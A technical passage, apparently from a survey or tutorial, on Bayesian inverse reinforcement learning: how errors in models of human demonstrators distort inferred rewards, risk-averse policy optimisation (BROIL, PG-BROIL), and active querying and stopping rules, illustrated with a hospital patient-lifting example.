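We can estimate $\beta$ from the data if the choices have different stakes. One kind of choice isn't enough, because every combination with $\beta\Delta = 1.73$ fits equally well. The very slow lift takes 5 more units of time than the slow one and causes the same strain. If the nurse follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1.73$, she will prefer the slow lift to the very slow one 98.7% of the time. Together, the two percentages determine both $\beta$ and her weights, because the weights sum to 1.

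If she instead slips 15% of the time regardless of the stakes, like Brown and Niekum's demonstrator, the same calculation gives a $\beta$ of 0.95, a weight on strain of 7/11 and a loss of 1.82 for the fast lift, although the true loss is 1. Overestimating the loss is the safe direction for an error here, but the method doesn't guarantee that errors will go that way.

Brown and Niekum mention an algorithm that learns $\beta$ from many demonstrations of differing quality, and leave the case of a few similar demonstrations to future work. A robot can also put a prior on $\beta$ and sample it together with the reward. The finite-sample guarantee for the sampled quantile also holds in this case, but it still doesn't cover errors in the formula.

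Recent work lets $\beta$ vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes it depend on context when people compare language model outputs. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot sets a separate $\beta$ for each feature before each question, based on what it expects the person to pay attention to. These values are assumptions, so a bound computed from them would depend on the robot correctly predicting what people pay attention to.

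### Which errors in the human model are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors are harmless with unlimited data. Let $f$ be the rule the robot assumes the human follows to turn a reward into behaviour, and $g$ the rule the human actually follows. The robot observes $g(R^*)$ and infers a reward $\hat R$ such that $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate ask when $\hat R$ has the same optimal policies as $R^*$, and when it ranks all policies in the same order.

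| Assumed model | Optimal policies still correct if | Full ranking still correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | no error at all | not even with a correct model |
| Boltzmann-rational | the human sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | only the weight on randomness is wrong |

Maximum causal entropy is a related model, in which the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

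Brown and Niekum's noisy demonstrator meets the condition in the Boltzmann row, since each optimal action is more likely than any other. Their bound failed anyway, because a correct optimal policy doesn't imply a correct estimate of the loss. In the lifting example at $\beta = 50$, the inferred reward still favours the slow lift, so a robot that optimises it acts correctly, but the estimated loss from using the fast lift is wrong.

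The theorem that a wrong $\beta$ is harmless also assumes that the reward can be rescaled freely. If the true $\beta$ is 1.73 and the robot assumes 50, it can explain the same behaviour by making every reward about 29 times smaller, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Brown and Niekum fix the scale, so the robot has to change the weights relative to one another instead. In the lifting example, the inferred weight on strain drops from 0.5 to 0.34.

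Assuming the wrong discount factor or the wrong physics is a more serious error. Skalse and Abate proved that if the robot makes either mistake, none of the three models guarantees correct optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later showed that even small errors of this kind can have large effects, although Skalse and Abate had earlier suggested that the effects would presumably be small.

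The later paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1, for opposite rankings. If the assumed discount differs at all from the human's, the distance can reach at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. The reason lies in potential shaping. Suppose the robot assumes a discount $\gamma_1$ and the human's is $\gamma_2$. Under $\gamma_1$, the robot can't distinguish $R$ from $R + \gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. But

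$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \left[\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed term is harmless under the human's discount, but the last term is a spurious reward for entering $s'$. With discounts of 0.91 and 0.90 and $\Phi(s') = 1{,}000$, the last term adds 10 to the reward on every visit to $s'$.

Skalse and Abate also show that under any continuous human model, including Boltzmann, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a nearly opposite reward. Two people with opposite preferences who hardly care about the outcome both act almost at random, so their behaviour is nearly identical.

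These results assume that the reward can be almost any function of states and actions. Restricting it to a weighted sum of eight state features rules out most arbitrary shaping, and Skalse and Abate say that such restrictions may avoid some of the failures. But the true reward must then satisfy the restriction too, and nobody can verify that from behaviour alone.

### When small errors cause large ones

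Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure error in the human model by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the inferred ones $\tilde\theta$.

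They begin with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any tolerance, they can construct a demonstrator who stays within that tolerance of the assumed model in every state, yet whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This works because each recorded action is a single point in a continuum. Their example multiplies the demonstrator's probability density by a billion in a tiny interval around the recorded action, which barely changes her overall behaviour but greatly changes what the recording implies about her reward.

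No real person is biased towards exactly the motor commands that end up in the dataset. Hong and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters, with a constant $\kappa > 0$. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter increases must not become more attractive again later. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|_2^2\right] \le \frac{2}{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right],$$

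where the average on the right covers the states that the human visits under her true reward.

This bounds the average over datasets, but Markov's inequality converts it into a high-confidence bound. If $\kappa = 1$ and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02, so the squared error is below 0.4 with probability at least 95%. However, nobody can compute the divergence without knowing how the person behaves under her true reward. Here $\theta^*$ is the reward that a perfect human model would infer from the same dataset, so the bound excludes any error from having too little data. The theorem bounds the error in parameters, which Skalse and Abate criticise because two rewards can have close parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders.

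Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discounts near 0.9, the bound is about 800 times the difference between the discounts. To guarantee a divergence below 0.01, the discounts must agree to within about 0.00001. The bound doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which excludes the shaping terms that cause the problem. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails, and Dragan says in her talk that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost".

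Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the optimistic reading on small problems. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues cloned a policy from these games and inferred the pad's position using human models that ranged from near-optimal to the cloned policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model approached the cloned policy. But the only unknown was one number, and inference could go wrong in many more ways for a robot with dozens of reward weights.

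### Using several models of the human

Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that assuming the Boltzmann model can badly harm inference when the simulated human has a different bias, such as short-sightedness. A robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model.

This suggests considering several human models at once. If $h$ stands for a model and $P(h)$ for its prior probability, the posterior becomes

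$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R)\sum_h P(h)\,P(D \mid R, h).$$

The bound then reflects uncertainty about how people err, and it keeps its Bayesian interpretation if the true model is on the list. If it isn't, more data usually shifts the weight to whichever listed model fits best, and the bound becomes overconfident again. A more cautious approach is to compute a separate bound under each model and report the largest. If the true model is on the list, the largest bound is at least as high as that model's bound, so the finite-sample guarantee holds without a prior over models. For the nurse who chooses the slow lift 85 times out of 100, the models with $\beta$ of 1, 10 and 50 give bounds of 2.25, 0.225 and 0.045, so the robot would report 2.25.

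Learning the human model from scratch along with the reward is harder. A nurse who always takes the best action under her reward behaves exactly like one who always takes the worst action under the opposite reward. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that a preference for simple explanations doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity.

A related problem arises when the person is still learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that we can't reliably infer a learner's reward just by assuming *no regret*, meaning that her average shortfall shrinks to zero over time. She may reveal nothing about how she ranks the options she stops choosing. The paper does bound the largest error in the inferred reward, based on how often she visits each state, but the bound needs Boltzmann-type assumptions, the same kind that caused the difficulty.

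### Judging by regret

Rankings avoid some of these problems, but they need a model of how people compare recordings. The ranking likelihood assumes that people add up the rewards within each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They define the *regret* of a segment $\sigma$ as

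$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

the total amount by which its actions fall short of optimal ones, and put negative regret into the Boltzmann formula in place of the summed reward.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One recording shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are evenly split between them. The first recording has zero regret, while the second has a regret of 4 because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. With $\beta = 1$, the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first recording.

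The choice of model also affects what can be learned from the data. Under the summed-reward model, comparisons between equally long segments are the same whether each second of a lift earns −1 or +1, but with +1 the best policy is never to finish. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences based on regret always determine the optimal policies, and that preferences based on summed reward sometimes don't. This is an identifiability result, so it gives no bound for a finite number of comparisons.

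To see which model fits people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the costs in a delivery game and asked them to compare segments. In 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the regret model predicted the choices better and led to better policies. But regret depends on $V^*$, so computing it requires the planning that rankings were meant to avoid. The experiments used an approximation. The model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful for a robot arm that moves unlike a human one.

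More recent user studies also found people departing from summed reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between short robot recordings, each displayed below its summed reward. For one kind of pair, most preferred the recording with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. *CRED* (2026) reports a better result from a tabletop task, where after six comparisons its method for choosing questions reached a median correlation of 0.97 between the inferred and intended rewards, against 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. But the instructions told participants what to value, so the study measured how well people can communicate a given reward, which is easier than working out their own.

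A model of the human can also be wrong about risk, because people tend to give rare disasters more weight than their probability warrants. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with this tendency recovered much better rewards for robots moving among people than a model based on average outcomes. The preliminary experiments used simulated preferences with the same tendency built in, so they show how much ignoring it worsens the learned rewards, but not how common it is.

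### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

A learned reward can depend on the wrong features even when the model of how people compare recordings is correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, labelled using the true reward. They then optimised one policy for the learned reward and another for the true one.

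| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the recorded spoons nearly always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar failure in a video game where the coin is always on the right, and agents learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

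A finite-sample bound on test accuracy wouldn't have caught the problem, because it covers new comparisons of the same kind as the old ones, and optimisation drives the robot into situations that the comparisons never covered. Tien and colleagues found that some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Noisy labels made the policies much worse, sometimes without lowering test accuracy. When the network couldn't observe the food on the spoon, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view.

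Removing irrelevant features helped in the reaching task but not in feeding, where the robot misused a relevant feature. Penalising the robot for leaving the training data made performance worse. Tien and colleagues think it is more promising to use varied data and ask for new comparisons during training. A single comparison between normal feeding and a spoon behind the head would be direct evidence against the signed difference. Similarly, one ranked recording of the do-nothing policy lowered that policy's bound in Seaquest.

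A robot can also combine demonstrations, rankings and corrections into one posterior by multiplying their likelihoods. The sampling guarantee still holds, but this assumes that errors in the different kinds of feedback are independent. If a nurse underestimates a patient's pain both when she lifts the patient and when she ranks recordings, combining the two kinds of feedback concentrates the posterior further on the same mistake.

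### Demonstrators who want different things

All of these models assume one person with one reward. Hong and colleagues pooled their ten players' games into a single policy, and note that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

Suppose two nurses put weights of 0.5 and 0.2 on strain. The first loses 1 if the robot uses the fast lift, and the second loses 0.8 if it uses the slow one. With $\beta = 10$, each follows her own preference more than 99.9% of the time, so the Boltzmann model fits each nurse well separately. If we pool 50 lifts from each, the data split evenly, and fitting the model to them gives a single nurse who is almost indifferent. The 0.95 value at risk of the fast lift is then 0.03, about a thirtieth of what the first nurse loses.

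If each demonstration is labeled with the person who gave it, the robot can compute a separate posterior and bound for each person. Each bound keeps its guarantee but relies on less data. For ten nurses, the sampler's guarantees hold at once with 95% confidence if each holds with 99.5%. If demonstrations are anonymous, the robot can fit a mixture of several rewards, but it must also infer how many groups there are and who belongs to which.

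Even with separate bounds, the robot still has to choose a lift. To minimize the larger of the two nurses' average losses, it should use the fast lift 44% of the time, which gives each nurse an average loss of 0.44. This treats a unit of loss as equal for both nurses, based only on the convention that each person's weights sum to 1. If the weights had Euclidean length 1 instead, the nurses would lose 1.41 and 0.97 when the robot used the lift each likes less, and it should use the fast lift 41% of the time.

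## Choosing cautious policies and knowing when to ask for more demonstrations

When the bound on a robot's loss is too large, the problem may be the policy or the data. Brown addresses the first by letting the robot switch to a policy that does acceptably under most of the plausible rewards, and the second by letting it ask for demonstrations in the states where its current policy risks the largest loss.

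### Averaging over the worst cases

Most Bayesian methods optimise the policy for the average of the plausible rewards. Suppose a hospital robot carries meals between two buildings, either along a paved path (10 steps) or across a lawn (4 steps). Each paved step has a reward of −1, which fixes the scale, but the robot has three candidate rewards for the lawn. Ignoring discounting, the returns are as follows.

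| Candidate | Probability | Cost of a lawn step | Return by the path | Return by the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | −10 | −4 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | −10 | −8 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −10 | −20 |

The lawn's average return is −6.8, so the policy for the average reward crosses the lawn. Optimizing value at risk leads to the same choice, because with probability 0.9 the lawn's return is at least −8, which is better than the path's −10, however low the lawn's return is under candidate C.

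*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases instead of the point where they begin. For $\alpha = 0.9$ the worst tenth consists of candidate C alone, so the lawn's CVaR is −20 and the path's is −10. For $\alpha = 0.8$ the worst fifth consists of candidate C and a third of candidate B's probability, and the lawn's CVaR is the average of −20 and −8, which is −14. A formula that splits candidates in this way, for any random return $X$, is

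$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0, \sigma - X)\right]\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, setting $\sigma = -8$ gives $-8 - (0.1 \times 12)/0.2 = -14$. Setting $\sigma$ to the other two returns, −4 and −20, gives −18 and −20, so the maximum is −14.

### Computing a cautious policy

Finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly on large problems. CVaR is easier because the formula above is concave. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used this to build BROIL, which looks for the policy that maximises

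$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)],$$

where $R$ follows the posterior and $\psi$ is a measure of performance, such as the expected return. With $\lambda = 1$ the robot optimises for the average reward, and with $\lambda = 0$ it considers only the worst cases. In the meal example with $\alpha = 0.9$, the robot takes the path when $\lambda$ is below about 0.76 and the lawn when it is above.

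BROIL does not search over policies directly. It searches over *occupancies* $u(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Every return is linear in these numbers. For $N$ sampled rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ with probabilities $p_i$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\;\; \lambda\sum_{i} p_i\, r_i^{\top}u + (1-\lambda)\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i} p_i z_i\right)$$

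subject to $u \ge 0$, $z_i \ge 0$, $z_i \ge \sigma - r_i^{\top}u$ and, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s', a')\,u(s',a').$$

The last constraint requires the visits to a state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. At the optimum, each $z_i$ equals the amount by which the return falls below $\sigma$, or zero if it doesn't. (The standard form in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the $z$ term, which would let the objective grow without limit.) Because the objective and constraints are linear, standard software finds the exact optimum. Dividing $u(s,a)$ by the total for its state then gives the policy. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states on a laptop in about two minutes, not counting the time to sample the rewards.

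The result depends heavily on the choice of $\psi$. In one test on a small grid, a single demonstration stayed on white cells, which left the robot unsure how bad the red cells were. When $\psi$ was the return, the most cautious policy still cut through a red cell, because under some sampled rewards white cells also carried a penalty and a detour crossed more of them. When $\psi$ was the return minus the demonstrator's return, the most cautious policy avoided red altogether, because departing from the demonstrator's behavior now counted as the risk.

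Policy loss also fits into the program, because the best possible return $V^*_{r_i}$ is a constant for each sampled reward. In the meal example, crossing the lawn has a loss of 0 under candidates A and B and 10 under C, while taking the path has losses of 6, 2 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0$, the best policy crosses the lawn in three runs out of eight. Its average loss over the worst tenth of cases is 3.75, against 6 for always taking the path and 10 for always crossing the lawn. But 3.75 is also an average over runs, so if the staff do care about the lawn, the robot still drives over it with three meals in eight.

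In another test, a factory decides whether to replace ageing machine parts at a known typical cost or to leave them and risk a rare but very high cost. The policy optimised for the average reward never replaced any parts. As $\lambda$ fell, BROIL replaced parts more often, and at $\lambda = 0$ it always did so in the oldest machines. This slightly lowered expected return but made the tail of bad outcomes much shorter. On the grid, BROIL also beat a worst-case method and a maximum-entropy method in both expected return and CVaR, though the comparison used the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for.

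BROIL's solution is exactly optimal only for the sampled rewards. With 2,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.99$, as in the factory test, the tail holds 20 samples, and the optimiser can pick a policy that happens to suit those 20. The reported CVaR is therefore too optimistic on average. A bound on the finished policy needs fresh samples, as it does for a policy picked from hundreds. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

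### Cautious policies for continuous control

The linear program needs a list of states and a known model of the physics, so it can't handle a robot arm with continuous joint angles. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) replaces the linear program with gradient ascent on the parameters of a neural-network policy. Each round of its algorithm, PG-BROIL, has four steps.

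1. Run the current policy several times.
2. Score the runs under every sampled reward $r_i$ and average them, which gives estimated returns $v_1, \dots, v_N$.
3. Try each $v_i$ as $\sigma$ in the CVaR formula and keep the best one, $\sigma^*$.
4. Move the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i} p_i\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{1}\{v_i \le \sigma^*\}\right)\nabla_\theta v_i.$$

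The indicator gives extra weight to the rewards under which the current policy does worst. Scoring the runs under many rewards takes computing time but no extra robot time.

The formula can be wrong when there are few candidate rewards, because it counts the reward at $\sigma^*$ in full even if only part of its probability belongs in the tail. For the lawn at $\alpha = 0.8$, candidate B should have a weight of 0.5 in the CVaR gradient, but the formula gives it 1.5. The error hardly matters with thousands of equally weighted samples, but three of the tests by Javed and colleagues used only three to seven candidates.

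In one of these, a simulated vehicle heads for a goal past a grey area. The area gives an average bonus of 5 per step but carries a 5% chance of a 500 penalty. With a high $\lambda$ the vehicle drove straight through the area, and with a low $\lambda$ it went almost entirely around. At $\lambda = 0$, the learned policy was worse than the one for $\lambda = 0.2$ in both expected return and CVaR. This would not happen with an exact optimiser, and Javed and colleagues attribute it to the abrupt switching of the indicator. A smooth measure of risk gave similar results.

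They then used Bayesian REX, the sampler described earlier, to infer the rewards from a person's preferences. In TrashBot, a vehicle should collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey border. It learned from three comparisons between human-steered runs. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm learned to move to a target from five comparisons, none of which showed it entering a region of uncertain value. Some of the tests then put that region in the arm's way.

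| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in uncertain region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Most probable reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, and RAIL is a variant that avoids occasional very bad runs. In TrashBot, the average reward for being in the white area was about as high as for picking up rubbish, so the robot could score well by staying there. Many of the sampled rewards penalised the white area, so a policy that also had to score well under those could do so only by collecting rubbish. In Reacher, the weight on the unseen region ranged from −1 to 1 across samples.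 Its average happened to be positive, so the policy trained on the average reward moved the arm into that region.

PG-BROIL also scored 23.9 in the video game Boxing, where the other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. But for TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best of several values of $\lambda$ (0.8 and 0.3), and a hospital would have no true score for choosing $\lambda$ this way. PG-BROIL's lead at Reacher's target is also small compared with the standard deviations, which are above 60 steps.

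Unlike the linear program, gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best policy for the sampled rewards, and it estimates each return from a limited number of runs. A valid bound on the finished policy is still possible. If the rewards are linear in the features and the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, errors in the estimated feature counts shift each sampled return by at most the largest single error. Hoeffding's inequality limits that error across all the features together. With three features, 1,000 simulated runs and 95% confidence, the limit is 4.9% of the largest possible feature total. Provided that the simulator is accurate, poor optimisation can weaken the guarantee but does not invalidate it.

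### Asking about the riskiest states

Sometimes no policy has a small enough loss, because the plausible rewards disagree too much. The robot then needs more information, and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule, called ActiveVaR, for choosing what to ask. For each state $s$ and each sampled reward $R$, the robot computes how much it would lose by starting there,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s),$$

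and asks about the state where the value at risk of this loss is highest. The policy $\pi$ is the best one for the most probable reward so far. After every answer the robot samples a new posterior, recomputes the policy and chooses again.

With an older method, the robot asks for a demonstration in the state where it is least sure which action is best. Suppose that in one state the posterior is evenly split between two actions, but the wrong one has a loss of only 0.1. In a second state the robot is 90% sure, but a mistake has a loss of 10. The older method selects the first state, while ActiveVaR selects the second because its 0.95 value at risk is 10. If the chance of a mistake in the second state were 4% instead, its value at risk would drop to zero and ActiveVaR would not select it. Ranking the states by CVaR, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, would avoid this because the second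 state's CVaR would still be 8.

The demonstrator can answer by naming the right action, or the robot can act out a short run from the risky state and ask for a critique of which parts were good. On 8 by 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than the older method when it asked for actions. When it asked for critiques, it learned less per question than a method that calculates the expected information from each possible answer, but that method took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

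Targeted questions help most when informative states are rare. On one grid with a barrier, random questioning took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as targeted questioning to bring the largest loss from any starting state below 0.01. With dense features, where almost any state is informative, the advantage of targeting was small.

The method also worked for setting a table, where the robot had to learn to put a vase in the centre or a spoon in a bowl. The robot generated 50 random arrangements, picked the one with the highest risk of a misplaced item and asked where the item should go. Over 100 trials, this led to smaller placement errors than asking random questions, and the average 0.95 value at risk stayed above the average worst error on 200 test arrangements. The demonstrations were synthetic, and the learned preferences were then tested on a real robot arm.

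### Deciding when to stop

Active questions still need an end point. A threshold on raw loss is hard to choose because the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the loss by that of a robot acting at random:

$$\mathrm{nEVD}(\pi, R) = \frac{V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\mathrm{random}}_R}.$$

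The value is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a random one. After each demonstration the robot samples rewards, computes the best policy for the most probable one, and bounds the 0.95 value at risk of its normalised loss. If the bound is at or below a chosen threshold, the robot says that it has seen enough. (A percentage can still mislead. If a robot lifting at random would drop the patient, 10% of the gap to that policy could be a serious injury.)

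When a hospital already has a working policy, the robot can instead stop once it is confident of beating it by some percentage. Trinh and colleagues define the improvement as

$$\frac{V^{\pi}_R - V^{\mathrm{base}}_R}{V^{\mathrm{base}}_R}.$$

The formula works only when the baseline's return is positive. In the meal example under candidate A, replacing the path with the lawn raises the return from −10 to −4, but the formula gives −60%. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline's return gives the intended +60%.

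The experiments compared the loss rule with two simpler ones. The convergence rule stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the validation rule stops when the policy agrees with every held-out demonstration. The test settings were a grid, a driving simulator, a lunar lander and a task of guiding a robot past a lava pit, all with optimal simulated demonstrations. The experiments measured performance with an F1 score, which is 1 if the robot makes no false declarations and misses no chance to stop.

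On the grid and driving tasks, the loss rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. Across the tests, its F1 scores were significantly higher than the convergence rule's but not significantly higher than the validation rule's. In the two continuous tasks, it needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either of the other rules. The convergence rule stopped slightly earlier on the grid and driving tasks, but often too early, because a policy can stay the same when the last few demonstrations merely repeat each other.

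Trinh and colleagues also calculated that, on a common set of grids, Abbeel and Ng's older feature-count bound would require 64,963 demonstrations for a normalised loss of 0.5 and 1,624,056 for 0.1. The improvement rule had F1 scores of at least 0.95 at thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60%, but on the grid and driving tasks it needed demonstrated actions in about 67% of all states. Letting the robot choose the states cut the requirement by about 13% for both rules.

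Eleven people then taught the grid and driving tasks through a web page, without knowing which rule was running. They were given a reward function to teach on the grid and designed their own for driving. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's policy matched what they wanted.

| Rule | Grid: states demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: states demonstrated | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
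| Loss bound, threshold 0.3 | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Convergence | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Validation | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in rating were not. Participants needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, probably because they picked instructive states instead of random ones. On average, 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal. Ratings are only indirect evidence about the bound, since a participant may like a policy whose loss is above the threshold.

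### Checking the bound after every demonstration

A robot that checks its bound after every demonstration has many chances to stop by mistake, sometimes because of the random sampling of rewards. Suppose the true value at risk is just above the threshold during 20 checks, and each check has a 5% chance of underestimating it. If the samples are independent, the robot stops wrongly with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The algorithm by Trinh and colleagues does not correct for this.

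This is easy to correct. If check number $n$ uses an error probability of $\delta/(n(n+1))$, these probabilities sum to at most $\delta$, however long the robot continues. At the 20th check with $\delta = 0.05$, the earlier index formula then gives the 975th of 1,000 sorted losses instead of the 961st. Even without the correction, the underestimate is usually small when there are thousands of independent samples.

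Misleading demonstrations are harder to deal with. Suppose 90% of nurses prefer the slow lift and 10% prefer the fast one. Each nurse values her preferred lift by 1 more than the other and follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, so she demonstrates her preferred lift 73.1% of the time. The robot has all this information, uses the lift she is more likely to prefer, and stops asking for demonstrations when the probability that she prefers it reaches 95%. One slow lift is enough, since it raises the probability that she prefers the slow lift from 90% to 96%. To settle on the fast lift, the robot needs to see six more fast lifts than slow ones.

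The formula for a random walk between two barriers gives the chance of ending with the wrong lift. The table also lists three alternatives.

| Stopping rule | Wrong for nurses who prefer slow | Wrong for nurses who prefer fast | Wrong overall | Average lifts from a nurse who prefers slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, checked after every lift | 0.2% | 36.7% | 3.8% | 2.1 |
| 95%, checked once after ten lifts | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 10 |
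| 99%, checked after every lift | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 6.5 |
| Always-valid set of rewards | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 8.6 |

Overall, fewer than 5% of nurses get the wrong lift, so the first rule meets its guarantee. The guarantee holds for any stopping rule that depends only on the demonstrations, provided that the prior and the human model are right and the posterior is exact, because the posterior already accounts for everything the robot saw, including the earlier checks. But nurses who prefer the fast lift get the wrong one more than a third of the time. Checking once, after ten lifts, would reduce their error rate to 2.8%, though it may also leave the robot undecided.

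The last row uses a set of rewards that stays valid however often the robot looks. After each demonstration, the robot keeps every reward $R$ for which

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R)} \ge \delta,$$

and it stops when the largest loss over the set is below the threshold. By Bayes' rule, the true reward $R^*$ drops out only if $P(D)/P(D \mid R^*)$ rises above $1/\delta$, where $P(D)$ is the prior average of the likelihood. If the nurse follows the assumed model, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never changes. Ville's inequality says that such a ratio, which can't be negative, ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The set therefore contains the true reward at all times with probability at least 95%, whatever that reward is, as long as the prior gives it some weight.

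In this example, the extra protection requires about six more lifts from a typical nurse. It also takes more computation, because the robot must search for the largest loss over a whole set instead of sorting samples, and must estimate $P(D)$, which the usual random walk through the rewards never calculates. It is simpler to fix a few checking times in advance or raise the required confidence, as in the second and third rows. Those figures apply only to this example, and a rarer type of nurse would need a higher threshold.

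### Caution about the wrong rewards

None of these rules works if the true reward has almost no weight in the posterior. For the hurried nurse, who used the fast lift in 15 of 100 demonstrations, assuming $\beta = 50$ gave that lift a 0.95 value at risk of 0.045 instead of a loss of 1. Averaging over the worst 5% of cases raises the estimate only to about 0.05.

CVaR does protect against moderate errors in the posterior's weights. It equals the lowest expected return that reweighting the sampled rewards can produce if no reward's probability grows by a factor of more than $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the factor is 20, which covers a reward whose probability should be 20% but is 1%. The hurried nurse's reward is far beyond this range, because each of her 15 fast lifts had a probability of about $e^{-50}$ under it.

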